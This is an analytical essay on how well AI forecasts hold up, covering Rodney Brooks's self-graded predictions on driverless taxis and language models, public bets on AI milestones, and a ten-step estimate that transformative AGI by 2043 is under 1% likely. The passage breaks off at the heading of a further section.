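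The conversational agent is harder to grade. Brooks said in January 2024 that half of it had arrived, because people could talk aloud to ChatGPT and it did not fall into recognisable patterns. But it could not update any memory beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he still thought nobody had built the agent he had described. He gave the deployment date only as "2025", without NET or BY, so it is unclear whether he meant an earliest or a latest date.

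In the entry about the end of the era of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), Brooks predicted newspaper stories, not a change in the technology. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) reported more and more opinion pieces on the theme but said reporters had not reached the tipping point. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) admitted that he had made one "hot headed" prediction in the AI table out of emotion. He probably meant this one, which had just fallen due.

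### Are Waymo's taxis driverless?

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and it told Brooks that it gave four million rides in 2024. Brooks (2025) conceded that the San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had said would not exist before 2032. But he created a new category for it, "hemming and hawing", instead of counting it as a miss. The category is for cases where an event seems to have happened but the technology is not what companies had promised.

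He objects that people still help the cars. He describes three groups: customer agents passengers can call, remote staff who give the cars instructions, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. The remote staff can override the car's own plan, for example by telling it to move into the next lane and go around a parked truck, but they do not steer or brake.

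A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this help works. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm the decision, according to a company statement that Brooks quotes. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests piled up, some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it would update the cars to handle power cuts more decisively. The cars could do much of the driving in an emergency, but the service still depended on having enough people to answer their requests.

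Nobody in this dispute has good figures for how often staff intervene. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports of once every one or two miles, and a year later he wrote "every few miles". A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) had heard from friends that staff intervened less than once every 100 miles. For five-mile rides, Brooks's January 2025 figure would mean several interventions per ride, while the commenter's would mean fewer than one every twenty rides.

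Remote help matters to Brooks because it affects the economics of driverless taxis. They were supposed to be much cheaper because nobody would have to pay a driver. Every remote worker reduces that saving and makes it harder for a company to expand to more cities.

The commenter thought Brooks was being "too self-congratulatory", and argued that Brooks's definition was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would ever qualify. Brooks could still reject the service, the commenter said, even if staff intervened only once in 1,000 miles.

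Brooks stated his strict definition years before the San Francisco service, so he did not invent it to escape this miss. In January 2019 he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". In January 2021 he told reporters to ask whether remote staff could set a point for a stuck car to drive to, which is close to what Waymo's staff do. However, neither statement is in the prediction itself, and a person who occasionally answers a query from a car is not obviously "operating" it. The commenter is right that Brooks never said how much help would be acceptable.

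He also objects to where the cars stop. The prediction is about a service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, and Waymo sometimes leaves him half a block from his house. But an earlier entry in the same table describes taxis with dedicated stops, marked like bus stops, so "arbitrary" most naturally means without such stops. On that reading, a service qualifies if its cars take passengers to almost any address, even if they park a few doors away.

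In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition of a driverless service for his prediction about 50 cities. He would count Waymo-style services with remote staff, "since the world has changed out from under me", but not cars with a safety driver in a front seat. This was generous, because it made the prediction easier to refute. But if such a service counts in 50 cities, it should also count in one, and then his 2032 date for one city was eight years too late.

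Under his strict definition, the prediction should still be open, since a company could remove the remote staff before 2032. But his total of 19 open predictions is correct only if this one is excluded, so he seems to have closed it. An outsider should either call it a miss or keep it open. Brooks could have avoided most of the argument by making two predictions in 2018, one for a taxi with nobody in it and one for a taxi that needs human help less than once in some number of miles.

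### What he missed about language models

Brooks answers "No and yes" when asked whether he saw large language models coming. He says yes because he had predicted that something new would become the accepted big thing in AI no earlier than 2023, and that researchers had already published its essential ideas. ChatGPT became famous around the start of 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, dates from June 2017. He says no because he had no idea that the new thing would be language models, and he admits he was lucky with the year.

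Even the "yes" is doubtful, because the original entry asked for a big thing "beyond deep learning". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, a year before his earliest date, Brooks (2022) named transformers among the candidates but complained that all of them seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if nothing else arrived, but two years later he gave himself a good one. In his January 2026 post he again describes language models as built on deep networks, so by his earlier standard the prediction has not come true, though it has until the end of 2027.

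His comments at the time also show that he underestimated the technology. In January 2021 he classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities". In January 2022 he wrote that something was going on with language models, but "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine". By 2025 he was calling the models amazingly good with language and admitting it was a surprise that they worked so well.

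None of this counted against him on the scorecard, because he had made no dated predictions about writing, translation, programming or mathematics. He still thinks language models produce text that sounds like an answer instead of answering. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a program to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. But he says coding assistants have since made real progress.

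### How much a lower bound can prove

A no-earlier-than prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If Brooks says "no earlier than 2028", he is equally correct whether the event comes in 2028, in 2060 or never. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was about 8%, so "not before 2020" or "not before 2026" would also have been correct. A cautious forecaster can therefore build a perfect record by choosing early dates.

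The paler blue partly corrects for this, because Brooks uses it to admit that a safe date was much too early. He gave it to his prediction that no US freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, but nobody was building one. He said the same of garages where cars park themselves, and asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that something would not happen when nobody was working on it.

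By October 2026, 17 of the 36 NET dates had passed, and none of those predictions had clearly failed on Brooks's definitions. If the 17 were independent, this record would show only that such predictions hold more than about 84% of the time, with 95% confidence. They are not independent, because six concern driverless vehicles and would probably have failed together if the technology had matured quickly. Three others concern the opinions of investors, researchers or journalists. For the one about investors, Brooks said there would be no way to know exactly when things changed.

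The no-change rule would also have got all 17 right, but Brooks did better than the people he was arguing with. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions about driverless cars that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and according to Brooks none has come true in the sense people meant at the time. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robot taxis on the road in 2020, and it had none. Beating these forecasts is only weak evidence of skill, because company executives have reasons to promise early dates.

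Brooks's BY dates, the latest by which he expects something to happen, are a better test of his sense of timing, because he can miss them by expecting progress too soon. Eight of the ten now have a verdict. Four held, including one for something he described as already happening when he made the prediction. Two failed because Brooks, though a well-known sceptic, was too early. One was for weekly tourist flights, and the other was for a second US company to carry people into orbit by 2022, which Boeing did in 2024. The remaining two are the doubtful entries about deep learning.

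Brooks's predictions don't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them or check his calibration. "No earlier than 2032" could mean he was 60% confident or 99% confident, and a miss would count far more against him in the second case. He could have given an event a 5% chance of happening before 2028 and a 50% chance by 2040. A judge could then have marked him down for predicting dates that were too early as well as too late.

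### A forecaster who grades himself

Brooks says he has not changed the wording or dates of his predictions since 2018, but the date for the first driverless taxi service differs between his scorecards. It is NET 2022 in the scorecards for 2019, 2020 and 2021, and NET 2021 from January 2022 onwards. This may be a copying error, and the prediction is correct with either date, since by his account no such service existed by the end of 2021. An independent record would have shown which date was the original. Another commenter on Hacker News recommended registering the predictions with an outside site such as Metaculus or Manifold.

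Press coverage has not provided the missing check. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) praised Brooks for putting technology companies' promises in perspective. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) called several of his spaceflight predictions accurate because their dates had passed. A no-earlier-than prediction only requires that the event not happen before the given date.

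Brooks's decisions to judge predictions before their dates are mostly sensible, and he marks the ones from July 2026 with asterisks. Waiting until January 2028 to grade his prediction about robots for elderly care is unlikely to change the result. But judging a prediction early still requires a forecast about the time remaining. Brooks predicted that no Hyperloop, which would carry passengers through low-pressure tubes, would run regularly between two cities before 2050. He declared himself right in January 2024 because no operating company was still working on it. A new company could still start work before 2050, so that prediction should stay open.

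In January 2021, Brooks refused to let forecasters blame Covid for missed deadlines. He argued that unexpected obstacles always delay technology and that people who predict early dates fail to allow for them. The same rule should apply to his own forecasts when a technology arrives in an unexpected form, as Waymo's did, but he is most lenient with himself in such cases.

To his credit, Brooks stays within subjects he knows. In 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then trading at around $13,000, would fall to $200. He left that prediction out because he had no experience pricing cryptocurrencies and no basis for a date.

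### Machines in the world and programs on a screen

Brooks's good results come mostly from forecasts about technology that has to work in streets and homes. Of the 14 entries in his AI and robotics table, six are about robots and six are about opinions or fashions in the field. Only two are about what software can do: the conversational agent, and an AI system with the continuing existence of a mouse, which he predicted for no earlier than 2030. His record is reasonable evidence that he judges robots well, but almost no evidence about his software forecasts, though his remarks about GPT-3 suggest he is less reliable on them. The 2022 superforecasters similarly underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture.

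Physical machines face obstacles that a chatbot mostly avoids. A delivery robot has to climb unfamiliar steps, open a bin it has never seen and avoid hurting anyone, and its maker has to build and repair every copy. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks explains more generally that ideas and deployments move at different speeds, and that people make bad predictions when they confuse the two. He says new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Language models were built on decades of neural network research, though their development can seem faster because ChatGPT came about five and a half years after the transformer paper.

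Software can also spread slowly when it has to replace something that works. Brooks's example is IPv6, a new internet addressing system that was supposed to replace the old one by about 2003. In 2024 the old system still carried more than half of internet traffic. Brooks makes a similar point about a 2016 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Radiologists now use deep learning tools, but Brooks says the world needs more radiologists than ever.

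Physical deployment can also be fast. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when Brooks made his predictions, and a total of 582 times eight years later. He had made no prediction about Falcon 9, and he says this growth surprised him.

### The predictions for 2026 to 2035

Brooks has added five predictions for the decade from 2026 to 2035, on quantum computers, driverless cars, humanoid robots, new kinds of neural computation and language models. They describe trends rather than dated events, which makes them harder to grade. One is that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He says dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so he could defend this prediction against almost any robot that falls short of a human hand.

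In his prediction for driverless cars, Brooks says that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox are the only companies that matter in the United States, and that the rate of human intervention will decide whether they make a profit. That rate would be a good basis for a forecast, but the companies do not advertise it. The head of a humanoid robot company has said that such robots will be in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks disputes this claim, which would be easier to test than a forecast about intervention rates.

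## Bets against AI milestones

Brooks wrote and graded his own predictions. In a bet, the forecaster has an opponent who must agree to the wording beforehand and has a reason to challenge the result. In three public bets, people who doubted that AI would reach a milestone bet against people who expected it to. The bets concern economics exams, pictures of foxes wearing lipstick, and a list of ten tasks that ends with a test of formal mathematics.

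### What odds reveal about belief

Bettors seldom state a probability, but the odds they accept imply a minimum. Someone who risks *R* to win *W* expects to gain only if they think their chance of winning is above *R*/(*R* + *W*), which is 50% at even odds.

A bet is stronger evidence of a sceptic's confidence when the sceptic stakes the larger sum. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet from August 2026 on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner, Andrew Ho, staked $240,000 on "no" against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Moll and Ho expect to gain only if they are more than 80% sure of a "no". MacAskill's side expects to gain if they put the chance of a "yes" above 20%, so they could think such growth unlikely and still want the bet.

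### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics. He had predicted a C−, according to Bet On It's *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, but it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, challenged him to a bet, and Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!*

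By 30 January 2029, an AI that Barnett chooses will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. Caplan will grade them as he grades his students. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five; otherwise he loses the $500 he paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an older one. Tabarrok had recently told Caplan that AI could already beat most of their economics students, so Barnett could expect him to be sympathetic.

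Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader ran the same exam on it. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He suspected that his blog post had got into the training data, but friends assured him that it had not. To check, he gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, which had no earlier exams for it to learn from. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) reports that it got the highest score in the class.

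GPT-4's first A was less secure than it looked. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett describes running the labour exam himself and giving GPT-4 66, six points above the lowest A. He tried to mark as strictly as Caplan, but GPT-4's answers also differed between the two trials. On a true-or-false question about credit markets, it answered "false" in Caplan's trial and scored 4 out of 10, then "true" in Barnett's and scored 10. Barnett was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet.

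Caplan had expected AI to earn a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams had an independent 50% chance of an A, an AI would get at least five As about 11% of the time, so his expectations implied that he was about 89% likely to win. After GPT-4 earned its first A, Caplan put his chance of winning at 10 to 15%, and said it would only be "via luck". He refused to concede, and the deadline is more than two years away. But developers have released much stronger models since, so Barnett is very likely to win.

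Caplan's written argument was broader than the bet. He claimed that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. An AI could get six As without refuting either claim. One reader of *AI Bet!* objected that exam results have little to do with the skills AI needs at work. Another criticised the base rate, arguing that someone who always predicts "no" will be right more than 95% of the time and still miss every technology that transforms the world.

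Caplan conceded more than the terms required, writing that base rates had failed him and that GPT-4 really was the exception. He still doubted that AI would soon change the economy dramatically, and made a separate bet about that with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he called his own summary of their disagreement "vague poetry" and then gave the literal terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy meets one of a list of conditions by the end of 2044, with Caplan judging whether that is plausible.

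### Five prompts for an image generator

In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw almost any object but often combined objects wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the ability to combine parts correctly "compositionality". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to solve such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as building human-level AI.

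They bet $100 at even odds. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator available, in Alexander's opinion, would make ten images for each of five prompts:

- a stained glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
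- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if three of the five prompts each produced at least one image that was right in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

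Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not generate people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he wanted some allowance for the robot farmer, which had only a little hat to show it was a farmer. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right within the ten images allowed and a third on its eleventh.

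Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge each of Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The ten workers split evenly over the llama, because the "bell" looked like a globe, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge's staff called themselves AI optimists and expected models to pass soon, but ruled that the bet should continue. Alexander retracted his claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245* and apologised to Vitor.

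Surge tested newer models in January 2024. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that they still fell short. The better one, DALL-E 3, satisfied two prompts. On the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), users had given a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. A forecast of "not by the end of 2023" would therefore have been right, contrary to the Metaculus forecast. The Metaculus users had to predict both the technology and Chen's strictness, and they may have misjudged either.

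Graders still disagreed in late 2024. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* credited Google's Imagen 3 with getting four of the five prompts right, while Alexander counted three in Imagen 3 pictures from that December. Alexander could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five prompts right on the first attempt, and Branwen agreed that Alexander had clearly won.

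The result does not fully support either man's claim. Alexander had predicted success within months, but Surge's workers were still rejecting the images a year and a half later. He won because the bet gave him three years. Vitor's claim looks worse, since 4o passed without being human-level AI. He could reply that drawing five scenes is not "truly solving" compositionality, but he had agreed to test his claim with those scenes.

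The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, made a similar distinction. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he granted that Alexander had a strong claim to have won the bet on its specific terms but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander himself had supplied some evidence for Marcus's view, since 4o made mistakes when he asked it for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a raven on its shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth and a newspaper with a particular headline. In 2022, Alexander had also conceded in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* that Marcus had made sensible points about how little five examples can prove.

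### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made his own bet on 30 December 2024, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of that year. Both men must approve the judges, who can count a task that nobody has attempted if they think it feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The AI may be adapted to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

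The judges will rule after the deadline, so all ten tasks are formally open as of October 2026. The table lists the question most likely to decide each one.

| Task | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Open; the terms give no number of films or permitted mistakes |
| Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Open; in early 2025, Metaculus users gave a similar feat a 99% chance by 2030 |
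| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations (invented facts) | Open; judges must decide which errors are "obvious" |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open; depends on how many failures "almost any" permits |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open; one invented case spoils a brief, but the number of briefs is not fixed |
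| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert | Open; human programmers seldom meet a bug-free standard at that length |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Open; a matter of taste, and one good book would not be enough |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Open; also a matter of taste |
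| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Open; scientists may need years to recognise one, and people must have done little of the work |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify | Open; a system must convert 20 papers out of 20, and Metaculus users gave a similar feat a 90% chance by 2030 |

Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks, so it must produce a prize-worthy screenplay, a scientific discovery, or both kinds of book, even if it can do the other seven tasks. Evidence about AI fiction is thin. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of predictions, a forecaster thought AI could probably turn one paragraph into a simple story game as good as the worst ones sold on the games store Steam. Passing such a low bar gives little idea of how close AI is to writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Rapid progress on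 FrontierMath is encouraging for the proofs task, but the benchmark tests answers, not proofs that a computer can check line by line.

If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Marcus therefore expects to gain if he thinks AI has more than about a 9% chance of falling short (2,000 divided by 22,000). Even someone who was 85% sure that AI would succeed would expect to gain $1,300 by taking his side. Brundage needs to be more than about 91% sure that AI will succeed. Even if he were certain that AI would do the seven other tasks, and the remaining three were independent, he would have to give each of those three about a 55% chance.

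The bet therefore puts only a weak lower bound on Marcus's confidence. Marcus and Brundage later added a note that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Other evidence suggests that Marcus's confidence was well above 9%. For example, he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000.

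Both men promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens, so neither will save money by winning. The winner will choose where all $22,000 goes. The 9% threshold still applies if each man cares only about how much money goes to charities he picks. If they like each other's charities, very little depends on the outcome except their reputations.

Marcus's main criticism of AI, as Surge AI summarised it, was that AGI would need fundamentally new approaches, not just larger models. The bet tests whether AI can do eight of the ten tasks by a certain date, whatever the method. If developers found a new approach next year and completed the list, Marcus would lose even though his criticism was right. He could also win because AI failed at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, even if larger models had solved the other seven tasks. Both men agreed that completing eight tasks would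 be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, but one reader thought the prize-level tasks demanded much more than general intelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

### How well betting tests a forecaster

Alexander's bet shows how much an opponent and fixed terms can improve a forecast. Without them, his September 2022 claim would probably have stood, and Vitor could have argued indefinitely about what "solving" meant. Fixed terms also prevent Caplan from replacing his exams with a harder test now that GPT-4 has done well on them.

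Three bets are too few to measure anyone's calibration, and only one of them has a result. Even a long record can mislead, because bettors choose which bets to take. Caplan had won 24 in a row when Barnett challenged him. If those bets were independent, we can be 95% confident that he wins more than about 88% of the bets he accepts. In the comments on a 2017 Econlib post, one reader suggested that he might be taking only the obvious ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Caplan's wins still meant something important. Both can be right, because picking safe bets takes judgement. But Caplan's judgement about other subjects did not prevent him from making a large error about AI's performance on exams.

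People also bet for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. According to a reader's comment on *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (2016), the economist Tyler Cowen complained after losing a bet with Caplan about unemployment that the end of a bet becomes about the "relative status of the people in question". Another reader thought Cowen had little to be upset about, since he had needed only a 9% chance of being right to justify the bet, the same threshold as Marcus. The writer Freddie deBoer said he wanted publicity when he offered Alexander a bet about AI's effects over three years. He wrote in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that nobody takes scepticism seriously any more without a bet.

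Long bets also distort the odds. Suppose prices rise by 3% a year and Caplan pays Barnett $1,000 in 2029, returning his $500 stake with $500 in winnings. That money would buy what about $840 bought in 2023, so Barnett needs to be about 60% confident, rather than 50%, to come out ahead. The two men allowed for expected inflation when they set the terms, but Caplan noted that high inflation kept reducing the real value of what he might have to repay. If either man dies or can't carry out the terms, Caplan's heirs keep the $500 stake.

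A bet with precise terms can also fail to test what the two sides disagree about. Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union by 2020, and he won because Britain did not leave until the end of January 2020. In the comments on Bet On It, a reader argued that the original dispute was about whether the EU would collapse, and that one country's departure was a very bad test of that.

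Bets with looser terms leave the result to a judge, who may not be able to decide it. In 2017 Brundage bet another blogger $100 that a program would beat professional players of the strategy game StarCraft in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals that year, but it may have won by entering commands faster than a person could. The blogger had assumed that a match would be fair in this respect. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* lists the bet's status as "Unclear".

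Bets would be more informative if bettors also published a probability, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did for the Mathematical Olympiad. Of the sceptics in these three bets, only Caplan gave a probability of winning, and he did so after GPT-4 had changed his mind.

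## A ten-step argument against transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that would have to happen for AI to be able to do nearly all human work by 2043. They gave each a probability and multiplied the ten numbers to get 0.4%. This is a conjunctive estimate, meaning the probability that several things all happen.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote the paper for an essay contest that Open Philanthropy ran. The contest's judges had put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had written his doctorate on possible successors to the silicon transistor. He had also won prizes in several forecasting contests, including about $4,200 in the 2022 tournament that asked about the Mathematical Olympiad.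 Both men expected "stunning advancements" in AI within twenty years and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

If transformative AGI has not arrived by 2043, the result will favour the paper's estimate of 0.4% over a judge's 10% by a factor of only 1.11 (99.6% divided by 90%). If it has, the result will favour the judge's estimate by a factor of 25 (10% divided by 0.4%). Until then, people can assess the paper's estimate only by checking its reasoning.

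### What would count

The contest asked about AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and took it to mean systems in large-scale use by 2043. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. This limit is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less than that.

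Many impressive systems would fall short of this definition. An AI as intelligent as a person, able to advise governments and write best-selling books, would not count if it cost too much to run. Self-driving cars that put every professional driver out of work would not count either. The forecast could therefore prove correct even if most people agreed that AGI had arrived. Sanders later said he would have given a higher probability to AI as smart as a human, or to AI that doubled the world's output.

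### The ten steps

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column multiplies the figures up to that point.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| The computing for one human-equivalent AGI falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
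| Companies invent good, cheap robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not delay AGI past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI systems do not themselves cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

To estimate the chance that researchers would invent the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at four problems that seemed much easier than AGI: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers had worked on all four for a decade or more without fully solving any of them. They conclude that something fundamental is missing, but put the chance at 60% because researchers had made large advances in the previous decade and had twenty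 years left.

The learning step requires AGI to learn faster than people do. An AI chef that learned as human chefs do, by baking a soufflé, tasting it and changing the recipe, could not bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human. People take twenty to thirty years to learn a complex job. If AGI took as long and the necessary hardware appeared only shortly before 2043, there would be no AI chemists or lawyers until about 2073. Developers would need a shortcut, such as realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies that learn in parallel and pool what they learn.

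The robot step depends on cost and scale. If a robot body lasts 20,000 hours and can account for $10 of the $25 an hour, it can sell for $200,000, which was within the range of prices manufacturers were discussing. Scale is the harder problem, because for AGI to do the work of 500 million people, with bodies for 80% of the jobs, factories would have to build about 40 million robots a year. Readers who think AGI could be transformative without bodies can replace this step's 60% probability with 100%.

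For chips and power, the paper treats seven levels of need as equally likely, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to more than a billion. Its estimated chance of meeting the need falls from 98% at the lowest level to below 1% at the highest, and averages 46%.

The last five steps allow for events that might delay AGI past the deadline. For example, if a severe depression happens once in 200 years, the chance of one happening within a twenty-year period is about 10%. Half of such depressions might delay AGI past 2043, so the chance of a depression causing that delay is 5%. War has an estimated 30% chance of causing such a delay, largely because China might invade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

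### Where the 16% comes from

The step on computing cost lowers the overall probability more than any other. The paper starts with the human brain, the one known system that can do all human jobs, and estimates its speed in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires roughly once a second. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the subject, counted one operation per firing, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOPS. She often used 10¹⁶ to be safe.

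Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise her figures by a factor of 100,000. A factor of 1,000 comes from an experiment in which researchers needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron. The other factor of 100 comes from their argument that a neuron, which can fire about 100 times a second, does useful work even when it isn't firing. This puts the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS. In 2023, Nvidia's H100 chip supplied about 10¹⁵ useful FLOPS for perhaps $2.50 an hour, so matching the brain would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To get below $25 an hour and leave room for the costs of training and robots, the cost would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

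Better hardware could supply part of that. Computing power per dollar had been growing by about 27% a year, which would multiply it by about 38 after fifteen years and leave five years to manufacture the chips. The paper gives a 50% chance of a tenfold improvement, 40% of a hundredfold, 6% of a thousandfold, 2% of 10,000-fold or more, and 2% of none. The rest must come from AGI needing less computing than a brain. Nobody knows how much it will need, so the paper assigns a 10% probability to each of ten levels, from 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less to 10²⁵ or more, and only four of them offer any chance of success.

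| Computing that AGI needs | Hardware improvement that gets below $25 an hour | Chance of that improvement | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less | Tenfold or more | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ FLOPS | Hundredfold or more | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOPS | Thousandfold or more | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ FLOPS | 10,000-fold or more | 2% | 0.2% |

The contributions add up to 15.6%, of which 14.6 points come from the two lowest levels. The 16% is therefore mostly a judgement about how likely AGI is to need less than a thousandth of the computing the paper attributes to a brain.

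The step's probability also depends on whether a cost of exactly $25 an hour counts as a success, which it does not in the paper. For example, an AGI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOPS would cost exactly $25 an hour on hardware ten times better than the H100, and that combination alone has a 5% chance. Together, the combinations that cost exactly $25 have about a 10% chance, so counting them would raise the step from 16% to roughly 25%.

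### How much the total changes with the inputs

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. To reach 10%, the ten steps need probabilities with a geometric mean of 79% (0.79 to the tenth power is about 0.1). The geometric mean of their own estimates is 58%.

| Change to the ten steps | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
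| None | 0.4% |
| Raise computing cost from 16% to 50% | 1.25% |
| Remove all five derailment steps | 1.1% |
| Treat faster learning and robots as certain | 1.7% |
| Treat both as certain and raise computing cost to 50% | 5.2% |
| Raise each of the first five steps to 90% | 22% |

No single change brings the total near 10%, so critics can't reach a high estimate by disputing one figure. But a reader who is optimistic about all five technical steps gets 22%, well within the judges' range. The total is therefore much more sensitive to a mistaken view of AI that lowers several figures at once than to unrelated errors in individual figures.

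Sanders objected when people called the estimate overconfident. He pointed out that most of the individual figures reflect doubt, and that the product is small because many requirements are in doubt. He thought critics who were almost certain about several steps were the confident ones. His reply is fair provided that AGI needs every item on the list.

### The defence of the method

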